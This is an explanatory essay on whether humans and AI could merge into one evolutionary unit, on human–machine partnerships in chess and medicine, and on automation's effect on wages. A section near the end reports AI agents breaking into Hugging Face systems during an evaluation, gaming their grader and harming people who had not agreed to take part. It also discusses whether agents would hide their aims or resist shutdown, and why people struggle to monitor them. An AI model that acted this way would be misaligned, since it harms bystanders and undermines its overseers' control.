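People and machines would have less reason to fight over land and electricity if neither could survive or reproduce without the other. Some biologists think the two might one day join that closely, because some organisms have done so. According to *The first major transition* (2026), after such an evolutionary transition in individuality, natural selection acts mostly on the whole rather than on its parts.

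### How two microbes became one cell

Animals, plants and fungi are made of complex cells, which keep most of their genes in a nucleus. These cells descend from a partnership between a bacterium and an archaeon, a single-celled organism that looks like a bacterium but belongs to a separate branch of life. The partnership began roughly two billion years ago, and the bacterium's descendants are the mitochondria, which supply most of the cell's usable energy. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) recounts how, in 1970, the American biologist Lynn Margulis made the most influential case that mitochondria began as bacteria. She thought such mergers, which biologists call symbiogenesis, were a main cause of the major steps in evolution.

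The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg draw on the origin of mitochondria in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), an opinion piece in *PNAS*. They think two microbes began in a loose and possibly hostile partnership, and then one came to live inside the other. Whenever the host divided, its bacteria passed into the daughter cells, so a bacterium that weakened its host also harmed its own descendants. But the bacterial line lost most of its genes, many of which moved to the nucleus. Human mitochondria now cannot live outside a cell and have 37 genes, whereas a free-living bacterium usually has thousands.

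Biologists still disagree about how much this merger explains about complex cells. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) argues that mitochondria may have helped complex cells diversify without being strictly necessary for their origin, and that the nucleus mattered at least as much. There is less disagreement that the bacterium lost its independence.

Rainey (2026) warns in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees humans would be the host in a merger with AI, even though they came first and AI runs on what they build. When an archaeon and a bacterium merged to form the eukaryotic cell, the archaeon's side gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the bacterium became the mitochondrion, a specialised energy supplier. Rainey and Hochberg imagine AI as the centre that coordinates people's behaviour, memory and decisions,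 while people, like mitochondria, take the supporting role, providing bodies, energy and reproduction.

### An AI that children inherit

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) proposes a way for such a merger to begin without putting AI into human genes. Rainey imagines a law that requires everyone to have an AI device and requires parents to copy the contents of their devices to their child's. The devices differ because they have learnt from different users. If they also affect how many children people have, natural selection can act on each person and device as a pair.

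Rainey calls the law a scaffold, meaning an outside arrangement that makes separate things reproduce together before they have evolved to do so by themselves. He illustrates this with an experiment on two strains of bacteria that differed only in a fluorescent marker, red or green. The experimenters put mixtures of the two into 60 wells. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 communities nearest to an even mix and used each to start two new ones, with about 100 cells apiece. In a control, they chose the 30 at random. After 35 rounds, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every control community, but the selected communities still contained both strains because selection on whole communities had overcome the green strain's advantage.

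A scaffold may eventually become unnecessary. Suppose only one new community in ten resembles its parent. A parent that founds two communities then leaves 0.2 faithful copies on average. If a mutation makes the red cells interact with the green ones so that half of the new communities resemble their parents, the average rises to 1, and communities with the mutation spread. In theoretical models of this process, the mixture remained heritable even after the modellers removed the scaffold, but the experiment did not reach that stage.

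Families with AI devices would differ from the bacteria in an important way, because software companies update their products. When a company sends the same new model to every customer, it erases much of the difference in what families' devices have learnt, leaving little variation between the pairs for selection to act on. Selection would also be slower than changes in AI, since it can act only as people have children or fail to have them. Rainey calls such transitions "imminently realizable". That may be true of the law, but it is hard to believe that the evolution that would have to follow could happen soon.

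Rainey acknowledges that at first the devices would depend on people, but people could still manage without the devices. He also worries that governments or religious groups would tamper with what children inherit. He responds to the objection that hammers have shaped human life too by arguing that AI can learn from its user and respond immediately, so dependence may grow much faster.

### Three routes, and a test

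Rainey and Hochberg themselves point out a flaw in the comparison with the first complex cells. The archaeon and the bacterium had separate ancestors, whereas people made AI, much as they made language and agriculture. In his 2026 paper, Rainey therefore asks whether a transition can begin with something that a lineage itself produces, which he calls an autogenic transition.

Transmissible cancers are a partial evolutionary precedent, because they show that a product of one lineage can become a lineage of its own. A tumour that began in one Tasmanian devil now spreads from animal to animal, and its cells evolve as a separate population, although as a parasite. Most products of a lineage, such as duplicated genes, tools and languages, never separate from it in this way.

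Rainey describes three ways people and AI might become one unit. In the first, AI remains a lasting infrastructure that companies retrain and improve but that has no offspring. He thinks present large language models broadly fit this description. In the second, AI systems become lineages that reproduce independently and then form partnerships with people. These partnerships would need the kinds of sanctions and partner choice that hold other mutualisms together. In the third, children receive AI from their parents, as in his earlier thought experiment.

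Only independent AI lineages and inherited AI can create composite lineages. AI infrastructure may strongly influence who prospers and who has children, but the next generation consists of people, not new human–AI units descended from old ones. Rainey allows for a borderline case in which institutions let people reproduce only in conjunction with a particular AI system. Lo and Zhao classify present AI differently because they count each deployed copy as an offspring, but even under their definition, a copy made in a data centre does not reproduce with any particular person.

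The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) summarises the resulting test: human–AI units would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation, so that selection could act on the units themselves. Only variation clearly exists today, and the article notes that Rainey does not predict that anything will pass the test.

| Condition | A person with an AI system | A business with an AI system |
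|---|---|---|
| The units vary | Yes, because people use different systems in different ways | Yes, because businesses differ in their software, staff and routines |
| The units reproduce | No, because people have children without reproducing their AI systems | Rarely, although a franchise chain comes close when it opens new outlets |
| The units pass on their organisation | Weakly, when a child gets a parent's phone, apps or subscriptions | Partly, because software is easy to copy but staff still hold much of the knowledge |

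Businesses may pass the test before families do. Rainey suggests that a company could encode its routines, training and decision-making in a portable AI system, copy the system to a new place and recruit new people there. Markets would then favour the combinations of people and AI that produce the most successful descendants. This could happen within a few years and would not need a law about children. It would also leave people worse off than mitochondria, which reproduce with their cell, because the company could replace its employees and would choose and keep them for following the system's instructions.

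Becoming a single evolutionary unit would not make people and AI one mind. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) distinguishes evolutionary individuals from cognitive ones and notes that many biological collectives are evolutionary individuals but not cognitive ones. Shi ranks human–AI relations on five levels. People already use AI as a tool and as a support for memory and reasoning, and stable two-way routines are emerging. Some long-running AI agents may reach the fourth level, where shared records make each partner's future depend on their common history. At the fifth level, the person and the AI would jointly maintain and revise an understanding of events that both could use, which Shi considers "not established". Dependence alone does not create a shared mind, as with a driver who can't find the way without a navigation system.

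### Agüera y Arcas and the Santa Fe group

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, thinks life commonly becomes more complex through mergers. In *Computational Life* (2024), he and his colleagues filled a computer with short random programs. They repeatedly joined two at random, ran them as a single program that could rewrite itself, and separated them again. Programs that copied themselves often appeared and spread, although nobody had written one. Agüera y Arcas takes this as a model of how life began and argues that simple replicators then combine into larger ones.

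The mathematician Nils Barricelli had worked on a similar idea decades earlier. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* explains that he found replication and mutation alone gave his digital organisms little variety. But if each element has only two possible states, n joined elements can form 2^n different organisms, so twenty elements can form more than a million.

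Agüera y Arcas extends the argument to people and technology, because billions of people could not live as they do without machines, and machines could not exist without people. This shows mutual dependence, but Rainey's test also requires people and machines to reproduce together.

In September 2026, Agüera y Arcas and three others organised a working group at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, to ask whether symbiogenesis is a better model for AI than either a rebellious machine or an obedient tool. The institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* (2026) quotes another organiser, the sociologist James Evans, on the possibility that AI "in some sense becomes part of us". Google paid for part of the meeting and employs two of the four organisers. A company that sells AI may benefit if people regard its product as part of themselves, though that doesn't make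 the idea wrong. The group plans a position paper and has not yet reported results that could settle the question.

### Merging on purpose

Other people want to merge humans and AI deliberately. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs, the fifth of which is the merger of human and machine intelligence. He expects people to add machine intelligence to their own until it far exceeds their biological intelligence. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* calls his dates obsolete, partly because scientists remain far from understanding the brain. AI companies have built very capable systems without that understanding, so the objection counts more against his forecast of a merger than against his forecast of powerful machines.

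Elon Musk, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016, thinks humans and machines may become one, according to Vance's *The Merge*. He has long argued that people exchange information with computers too slowly, through fingers and thumbs, and that a faster connection would help them keep up with AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in a 2017 essay also called *The Merge* that two species that both want to dominate will come into conflict, and that a merger is probably the best outcome for people. He thought it had already begun, since phones and search engines influence what people do and think. He has since co-founded Merge Labs, which develops brain–computer interfaces.

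A brain–computer interface turns brain activity into commands for a machine. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a dossier compiled from the company's publications, reports that Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026, two years after its first implant. They are paralysed and use the implant to control a computer, a phone or a robotic arm. Several have reached 8 to 10 bits per second, the typical range for an able-bodied person using a mouse. Ten bits per second is equivalent to choosing one of about a thousand equally likely options every second. Some have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, with letters assigned to different fingers.

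The implants have not worked equally well for everyone. Some of the threads in the first participant's brain retracted. After Neuralink made changes, the signal was better in 18 of the next 20 participants. Neuralink also says the device has caused no serious adverse events, but this is the company's account of its own trials.

Paradromics (2026), another American company, announced in September that its first long-term participant, a woman with motor neuron disease, had spoken in real time with a voice generated from her brain activity. The company said she had received the implant in June and had talked to her grandchildren by phone, choosing her own words. Its trial aims to restore speech and computer control, but Paradromics says its technology will later power "direct AI interaction".

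The field is still small. At the end of 2025, Musk promised high-volume production of Neuralink's brain implant and almost fully automated surgery in 2026, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk* reported. By late November 2026, the company had implanted the device in a little over 30 people, according to AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026). The US Food and Drug Administration had just allowed a pivotal trial, which supplies the main evidence for approval, in severely paralysed people with the motor neuron disease ALS, but had not approved the implant for general use.

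These results matter a great deal to the participants, but they are weak evidence for the merger that Musk wants. The best participants control a cursor about as fast as other people do with a mouse. The implants therefore restore a lost connection, and nobody has yet shown that they can provide a much faster one. Neuralink's and Paradromics' devices read signals for movement or speech and do not add knowledge or judgement. Parents also don't pass implants on to their children, so by Rainey's test, a phone handed down from parent to child comes closer to starting a composite lineage than a brain implant does.

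### Would a merger prevent conflict?

A merger would prevent war between people and machines if it left no separate sides to fight. That would require the merged unit to keep its human part, which competition might make difficult.

Suppose people do a fraction h of a composite's work at a fixed speed, while machines do the rest k times faster than before. By a rule that computer scientists call Amdahl's law, the composite as a whole speeds up by a factor of

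1 / [h + (1 − h)/k]

If people do a tenth of the work and the machines become 100 times faster, the composite becomes only about 9 times faster, and it can never become more than 10 times faster, however fast the machines get. A rival without people becomes 100 times faster. If speed decides who wins, composites will be under pressure to remove their human part.

Mitochondria have lasted a very long time as subordinate parts of complex cells, but most of those cells still need the work they do. *Monocercomonoides*, which no longer needed that work, lost its mitochondrion. People may be easier to replace. Rainey and Hochberg expect them to provide energy and bodies, but AI already gets its energy from power stations, which robots may eventually run. For now, people supply skills and legal authority that machines lack. Governments could also require human approval for important decisions, though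 a country that did so might fall behind countries without that rule.

Kurzweil would reply that nobody needs to be left behind. If a person remains the same person while gradually replacing parts of the brain, the slow biological part can disappear without anyone dying. His reply depends on the disputed view that personal identity rests on memories and patterns of thought, not living tissue. It also requires technology that could transfer a mind, whereas present implants only read some of the brain's signals.

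Merging may also move conflict to a higher level. Complex cells arose from cooperation between microbes, yet they still eat one another. In a blog post, Bownds (2025) reads Rainey and Hochberg's article as suggesting that competition between cultures could become faster competition between combinations of cultures and AI. Companies and states with AI could fight in the same way. A single worldwide composite would have no rivals, but without selection between composites, no evolutionary process would keep its parts working for the good of the whole. It might still be peaceful, but that would depend on its institutions.

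The loss of autonomy is harder to avoid. Rainey writes that in every known transition the parts progressively lost their independence. Hochberg, quoted in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), says that such a loss would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since earlier losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of life. But a stable whole can be bad for its parts. The body kills its own cells when that helps the body, and nobody objects because cells, unlike people, have no plans or feelings.

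Hochberg and Rainey hope that studying past transitions will help people cooperate with AI and keep their agency, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025). As a practical safeguard, Shi suggests designing AI so that users can reject, reinterpret or delete what it remembers for them. People already give up some autonomy to employers and states, often to their advantage, but they can usually resign, vote or emigrate. A person who could no longer live without the AI would lose that kind of protection, even if they could still delete what it remembers.

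### Accepting succession

Some researchers think people should accept being succeeded by machines. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec describes intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, which will carry its culture forward without the limits of human biology. People would benefit from the machines' work for a time and then fade away, like ageing parents. Moravec also describes how a person might join the machines by having a robot surgeon replace the brain piece by piece with a simulation, but his hopes for the future don't depend on everyone doing so.

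Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the training of AI systems by reward), has argued since 2023 that AI will inevitably succeed humans. He reasons that no single authority controls the world, that researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain power over time. He therefore wants people to plan for succession and perhaps take pride in it.

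Even if Sutton's forecast is right, it does not show that the result would be good. Governments might also slow the process without forming a world authority, as they have done with some weapons. The comparison with children also has a weakness, because parents expect to die whether or not they have children, and good children don't hasten their deaths. Machine successors might displace people who would otherwise have lived and had families. It also matters whether the machines would have experiences. If they had none, they could preserve human science and literature with nobody left to enjoy them.

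Moravec and Sutton can argue that loyalty to one's own species is a poor reason to hold back minds that might be wiser and happier. Supporters of merger seem to disagree, since they usually want particular people to survive. But Kurzweil, one such supporter, expects the machine part of human intelligence to far outgrow the biological part. He would have to explain why the resulting mind is a surviving human when one of Moravec's machines, which also inherits human culture, is only a successor.

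## What have human–machine partnerships and failures shown so far?

Whether people and machines become partners or a single unit, people will have a real role only if they keep contributing something the machines lack. Chess has the longest record of how that contribution changes, because chess programs have improved for decades and every game has a result.

### Chess after Kasparov's defeat

In February 1996 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, beat IBM's computer Deep Blue 4–2. He lost the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997, the first time a world champion had lost a match to a computer under tournament rules. Kasparov then proposed a kind of chess in which each player could consult a computer during the game. He hoped human strategy and machine calculation would together produce better chess than anyone had seen. He tried it against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998, and the match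 ended 3–3.

From 2005, large "freestyle" chess tournaments allowed any combination of people and computers. Players called a human–computer team a centaur. Some entrants let an engine play by itself, so the results show how centaurs fared against engines playing without human help.

Human–machine chess teams had their most famous success in June 2005. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary computers and four engines. In the final they beat a Russian grandmaster and his strong colleague, who also had computers, 2.5–1.5. Some of their opponents were rated 1,000 points above them. Without computers, a player that far behind would expect to score about three points in a thousand games. A four-game final is a small sample, and some spectators suspected that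 a stronger player had secretly helped them. If they had no such help, their contribution was how they used the engines, since their own chess skill can hardly have made the difference.

At the second freestyle chess event, in 2006, the engine Rybka came third without human help. Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who has long promoted freestyle chess, reported that the organisers planned to lengthen the games so that people could play "a more constructive role", which suggests that people already needed extra time to be useful.

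In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan later compared 850 performances from the freestyle events of 2005–2008 with almost as many by engines alone from the same years, judging every move with Stockfish 4, an engine from 2013. The teams' advantage depended on how it was measured. They chose Stockfish's preferred move more often and accounted for 85 of the 100 highest scores on that measure, but the engines alone did slightly better on the size of their errors. Many of those engines had more thinking time than the freestyle players, which put the teams at somewhat of a disadvantage in the comparison.

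### How the advantage disappeared

Chow (2010) argued in *AI in Chess/Kasparov*, a February message to a mathematics mailing list, that the amount a human could contribute "keeps shrinking". Three years later, the economist Tyler Cowen explained why in Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013). A person could steer a chess engine's search, manage its time, prepare traps for a known opponent, or notice where two engines disagreed and have them analyze the position again. Most of these became harder as engines improved. For example, deciding which of two engines to trust is much harder when both are nearly perfect than when one has an obvious weakness.

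Cowen also noticed that whether people improved on an engine's play depended on how much time they had. In one-minute games, they had long been no help. In 90-minute games, the best teams of people and engines still beat engines alone in about 2008, but by 2013 some players thought they no longer did. People still helped when they had a day for each move.

The 2014 Freestyle Battle tested this at 90 minutes a game, with 15 seconds added for each move. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, reported that after 18 of the 29 rounds, teams had won 24, lost 13 and drawn 59 of their 96 games against engines, for a score of 53.5–42.5. That is an advantage of about 40 rating points, which luck could just barely explain over so few games. The teams had also played White, who moves first, more often than the engines had, and 20 of their 24 wins came with White. Against one private engine running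 on unusually powerful computers, the teams had won four games, lost four and drawn 22.

Nickel thought people were still better at choosing a long-term strategy and at weighing one engine's advice against another's. But they also lost time, made operating mistakes, and interrupted searches that an engine would have finished. The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) recorded that a human–computer team, or centaur, led by Anson Williams won the event with 20.5 points out of 29. That result is less impressive because 25 of the 30 entrants played as centaurs always or most of the time.

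In 2017 an engine won a similar tournament and the best centaur came third. Ozymandias and Steamhammer followed the event in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, a thread on a computer-chess forum. Ozymandias, who was competing, recalculated the standings after correcting results that seemed to have been decided by accident. In these adjusted standings, the two best engines had 11.5 points each after 20 rounds and the three best teams had 11, with most games drawn. The adjustments are one player's, and Ozymandias thought the leading engine had met easier opponents. The adjusted result is closer to a tie than to a defeat for the teams, but even a tie means that the human adds nothing to the engine's play.

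People kept their advantage longest in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines freely. Jon Edwards, an American who won the 32nd world championship (2020–2022), describes how that advantage shrank in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. In 2017 he beat the Russian correspondence champion with a move he had prepared before the game. Other players and their engines had missed it because it seemed at first to lose a piece. Then engines began to use neural networks, and such oversights became rare. Hans Berliner had won the world title in the 1960s with 12 more wins than losses. Edwards won it with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from a clerical error.

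One of Edwards's draws in that championship shows how little room was left for a human to improve on the engines. He had a four-step plan that he believed the engines could not find. After 37 moves he had forced his opponent to advance one pawn, but the next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and a player can claim a draw after 50 such moves. He had to try something else, and the game was drawn.

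The next final ran from November 2022 to August 2025, and ten people shared the title. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, lists 126 draws and ten wins, all ten of which followed from the sudden death of one player. According to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), a program rather than a person now decides which engine to follow, the task at which Cowen had expected people to remain useful longest.

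Chess may exaggerate how completely the human contribution disappears. The game is probably a draw with perfect play, so once engines stop making mistakes, no one can improve on their moves. Medicine and engineering have no such limit. The rules of chess also define winning, whereas Licklider expected people to set the goals and computers to do the routine work. The chess record therefore shows that within roughly two decades people can lose their value in finding good moves, but not whether they would also lose their value in choosing goals.

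### Partnerships outside chess

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments by other researchers, published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments covered doctors, students and paid online workers, and each measured how well people and the AI did alone and together. This gave 370 comparisons, expressed as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, so that experiments with different scoring systems can be combined. A negative value means the partnership did worse.

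| Partnership compared with | Type of case | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | All | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people or AI alone | All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of people or AI alone | Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of people or AI alone | Creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of people or AI alone | People better than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
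| The better of people or AI alone | AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI helped people, but that on average the partnership did worse than the better partner alone. Results differed significantly, in the statistical sense, between decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, and creation tasks, where they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. In creation tasks the partnership did better than either partner alone, though this gain rests on only 34 comparisons and could be chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide, since a person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the machine.

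The last two rows of the table matter most for the long run. Partnerships did better than either side alone when people were the stronger partner, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. In one of the experiments, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, but together they managed only 69 per cent. In the same experiment, people identifying birds scored 81 per cent and the AI 73, and together they reached 90. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the machine.

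A simple calculation shows how a person can become a burden without getting any worse. Suppose a question has two possible answers. A person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the person is right is

h(1 − a) / [h(1 − a) + a(1 − h)]

If the person is right 80 per cent of the time and the AI 70 per cent, the person is right in 63 per cent of their disagreements. That share falls to 17 per cent if the AI improves to 95 per cent accuracy, and to about 4 per cent if it reaches 99 per cent. The person could still help by recognising those few cases, but someone who overrules the AI as often as before will mostly replace right answers with wrong ones.

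People might do better if they took over separate parts of the work instead of checking every answer. In more than 95 per cent of the AI systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's advice, and only three experiments assigned separate subtasks in advance. Those three showed a small average gain (g = 0.22), but with so few comparisons it could easily be due to chance. Explanations of the AI's advice, which many researchers had hoped would help, made no significant difference.

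The average also combines experiments with very different results, and laboratory tasks may not resemble ordinary work. The analysis leaves out tasks that neither people nor AI can do alone, where a partnership would be most valuable. Most of its experiments predate today's AI systems.

Two medical trials published in 2025 used later language models. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Ethan Goh and colleagues asked 92 doctors how they would manage a set of written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors without it, but no better than GPT-4 alone. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the British public. The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People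 who used the same models did so in less than 35 per cent, no better than people who looked for information in their usual way.

People with AI did no better than the AI alone in either trial, which fits the earlier pattern for decisions. But the researchers had already written the cases out for the models. With real patients, someone must notice the symptoms and ask the right questions, and Bean's participants often gave the model too little information. A person might still be needed to gather the facts even when the machine reasons better from them, but only until machines can examine and question patients well.

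### What happens to the human partner

A partnership may also change what people can do by themselves, and in Go the change was for the better. AlphaGo, a program made by the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016. Minkyu Shin and colleagues, in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), examined more than 5.8 million moves professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a Go program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning. The quality of play had changed little for decades, but it rose after AlphaGo appeared. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these tended to be good.

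This measure favours players who imitate programs, because a program does the scoring. There was also no comparison group of professionals who had never seen what the machines could do. Still, the improvement was the players' own, because they had to play without help.

Using AI may have made some doctors worse at working without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study covered 1,443 patients and 19 experienced doctors.

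The researchers did not assign patients or doctors at random, so something else may have caused part of the fall. For example, the doctors were performing more colonoscopies in the later period and may have been more tired. Three months is also too short to tell whether the effect would grow or fade. If the effect is real, it matters whenever the system breaks down or makes a mistake, because the doctors who must step in have become worse at the task.

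Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, offer a possible explanation for the difference. They argue that tools have always changed people's skills, and that the danger comes from "unstructured delegation", in which people let a machine judge for them and nothing keeps their own judgement in use. Go professionals studied with a program and then played alone, whereas the doctors had AI assistance while they worked. The paper presents no data, and the two studies differ in too many other ways to test the idea. Hospitals could test it, for example by having doctors perform some colonoscopies without AI every week.

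Loss of skill would also make it harder to keep machines as tools under human control. People can replace a machine or switch it off only while somebody can still do its work, or while they can manage without that work. If people forget how to do the work, they become more dependent on the machine, even as it requires less human help to run.

### Machines acting against people's interests

In nearly all these partnerships, the machine gave advice and a person decided what to do with it. AI agents act by themselves, and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was much more hostile than a lost game or a missed adenoma. Many AI developers depend on Hugging Face, and the people whose systems the agents entered had not agreed to take part in any test.

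In this case, hundreds of agents clearly acted against people's interests on a large scale, so the problem went beyond one faulty copy. Anyone who expects machines to stay harmless because their makers intend them to be has to explain why this happened.

The break-in is weaker evidence that machines are competing with people for power. Much of the agents' effort was aimed at the system that graded them, which the pursuit of a high score is enough to explain. Evidence of a struggle for power could include agents trying to keep their access after it had stopped being useful for the test, resisting being shut down, or gathering resources for some later purpose.

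Victims are harmed whatever the agents' motive, but the motive affects how people should respond. If agents break rules to get a better score, developers can change what they reward and isolate their tests more securely. Agents that wanted lasting control would have a reason to behave well in every test and wait for an opportunity. By Omohundro's argument, pursuing a better score can also lead agents to seek control. The break-in suggests that a system may harm people as a means to an unrelated goal, but it does not yet suggest that a system will seek lasting control for the same reason.

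The episode also cannot show how often such things happen, because that would require knowing how many comparable agents had the opportunity to break into something and did not. An evaluation may put unusual pressure on agents to find a way round an obstacle, and ordinary users may give them easier tasks or less freedom, but ordinary users watch them less closely than researchers do.

Close supervision is difficult because people are too slow, which is also why they stopped being useful in fast chess. A supervisor who spent one minute on each of the roughly 1,200 agents in OpenAI's evaluation would need about 20 hours to check them all, and by then most of the observations would be out of date. People can still set limits beforehand and investigate afterwards, but to monitor the agents as they work, they would need other machines that do not join in the agents' behavior.

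## Has new machinery made people better off, and will it keep needing them?

People who can no longer improve on a chess engine can still earn a living at something else. Machines have taken over one kind of work after another for more than two hundred years, and most people now live far better than their ancestors did. How much this should reassure us about AI depends on why people's lives improved.

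### Growth and its pauses

According to the Maddison Project, a database of historical incomes, income per person worldwide rose from roughly $1,100 a year in 1820 to about $15,000 in 2018, adjusted for prices. Life expectancy more than doubled over the same period. Growth before 1800 was so slow that the economic historian Gregory Clark thinks the average person then lived no better than people had in the Stone Age. A better plough or a new crop led mainly to more people, who had to share the same land.

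Britain may have begun to escape earlier. Robert Allen's *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (2021) finds that average real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) were already growing between 1620 and 1770. *Unreal wages?*, by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, uses the pay of workers hired by the year instead of by the day, and dates the start of modern growth more than two centuries earlier than historians usually do.

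Growth has not always raised workers' wages, however. In Allen's account, output per worker grew in Britain and the United States in every phase since 1620, but the average real wage did not rise from 1770 to 1840 or after the 1970s. Wages also became more unequal in both periods.

### Engels' pause

Allen named the earlier standstill after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English factory workers in 1845. In *Engels' pause* (2009), Allen reports that British output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while the real wage rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, the real wage closed most of the gap, rising by 123 per cent while output per worker rose by 90 per cent, but few people who were already working in 1800 lived to see this.

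Allen explains both phases with one model. The new technology raised the demand for capital, and the rate of profit climbed from about 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth. Factory owners invested part of these profits. Until there was enough capital to make full use of the new technology, most of the extra output went to the owners, and capital's share of national income rose from 20 to over 40 per cent. Once investment had caught up, wages rose along with productivity.

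Other historians dispute the figures. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, compares several estimates for 1780 to 1840.

| Measure | Rise, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, in Allen's paper | 46% |
| Output per worker, in the newer data Crafts uses | 38% |
| Real wages, Charles Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wages, Feinstein's pay data with Allen's price index | 18% |
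| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Clark | 46.5% |

Clark's figures show no pause in wage growth relative to output. Allen replies that some of Clark's changes to the price index made it worse, and that even in Clark's series wages did not grow for a time. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the two higher wage estimates. He uses Allen's wage series but reaches a different conclusion from Allen about who gained.

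His argument depends on which prices one uses. Suppose a weaver's pay stays the same while the price of cloth halves and the price of bread does not change. The weaver can buy no more bread than before, but the employer must sell twice as much cloth to pay the weaver. British export prices fell similarly. Measured against the prices of what the country produced, wages rose by 65 per cent between 1780 and 1850, while output per worker rose by 54 per cent. Labour's share of national income was about 56 per cent in 1800 and 60 per cent in 1860. Profits also took a larger share, but at the expense of landowners.

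Crafts concludes that living standards rose slowly mainly because productivity did too. Output per worker rose by only 16 per cent in the fifty years after 1770. The population was also growing by more than 1 per cent a year. He estimates that in earlier times this growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter, but wages instead rose slightly.

If Crafts is right, the industrial revolution is a poor precedent for a technology that quickly shifts income from workers to owners. The period is also less reassuring, because British workers had decades to adjust to modest changes, and their experience cannot show how people would cope with much faster change.

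### Why work did not run out

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo explain why work has survived automation by dividing production into tasks. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which displaces workers but also makes production cheaper, raising demand for the tasks that people still do. New tasks also appear in which people have the advantage, such as repairing the machines or designing what they make.

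Suppose an economy has 100 tasks that each receive an equal share of spending, and people do 60 of them, so workers receive 60 per cent of income. If machines take over ten of those tasks, the workers' share falls to 50 per cent. The average wage is this share multiplied by output per worker, so it falls unless output per worker rises by at least 20 per cent. Machines that are only slightly cheaper than the people they replace will not raise output per worker that much. But if ten new tasks for people then replace ten that machines were doing, the workers' share returns to 60 per cent, and wages again rise in step with output per worker.

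David Autor and colleagues estimate that about six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialities that did not exist in 1940. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that new tasks roughly offset the effect of automation on demand for labour in the United States for four decades after the Second World War. After 1987, they estimate, new tasks restored only about half of the demand that automation removed. Their theory does not guarantee that new tasks will balance automation.

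In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Simon Johnson add that workers need the power to claim a share of the gains. They criticise the belief, which they call the "productivity bandwagon", that better technology automatically raises wages. The cotton gin, which separated cotton fibre from seed, made the American South much richer, but enslaved people gained nothing from it. Plantation owners expanded cotton growing, moved more enslaved people to new land and drove them harder. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that the gains spread in Britain in the later nineteenth century because railways and other industries created new kinds of work, and because workers formed unions and won the vote.

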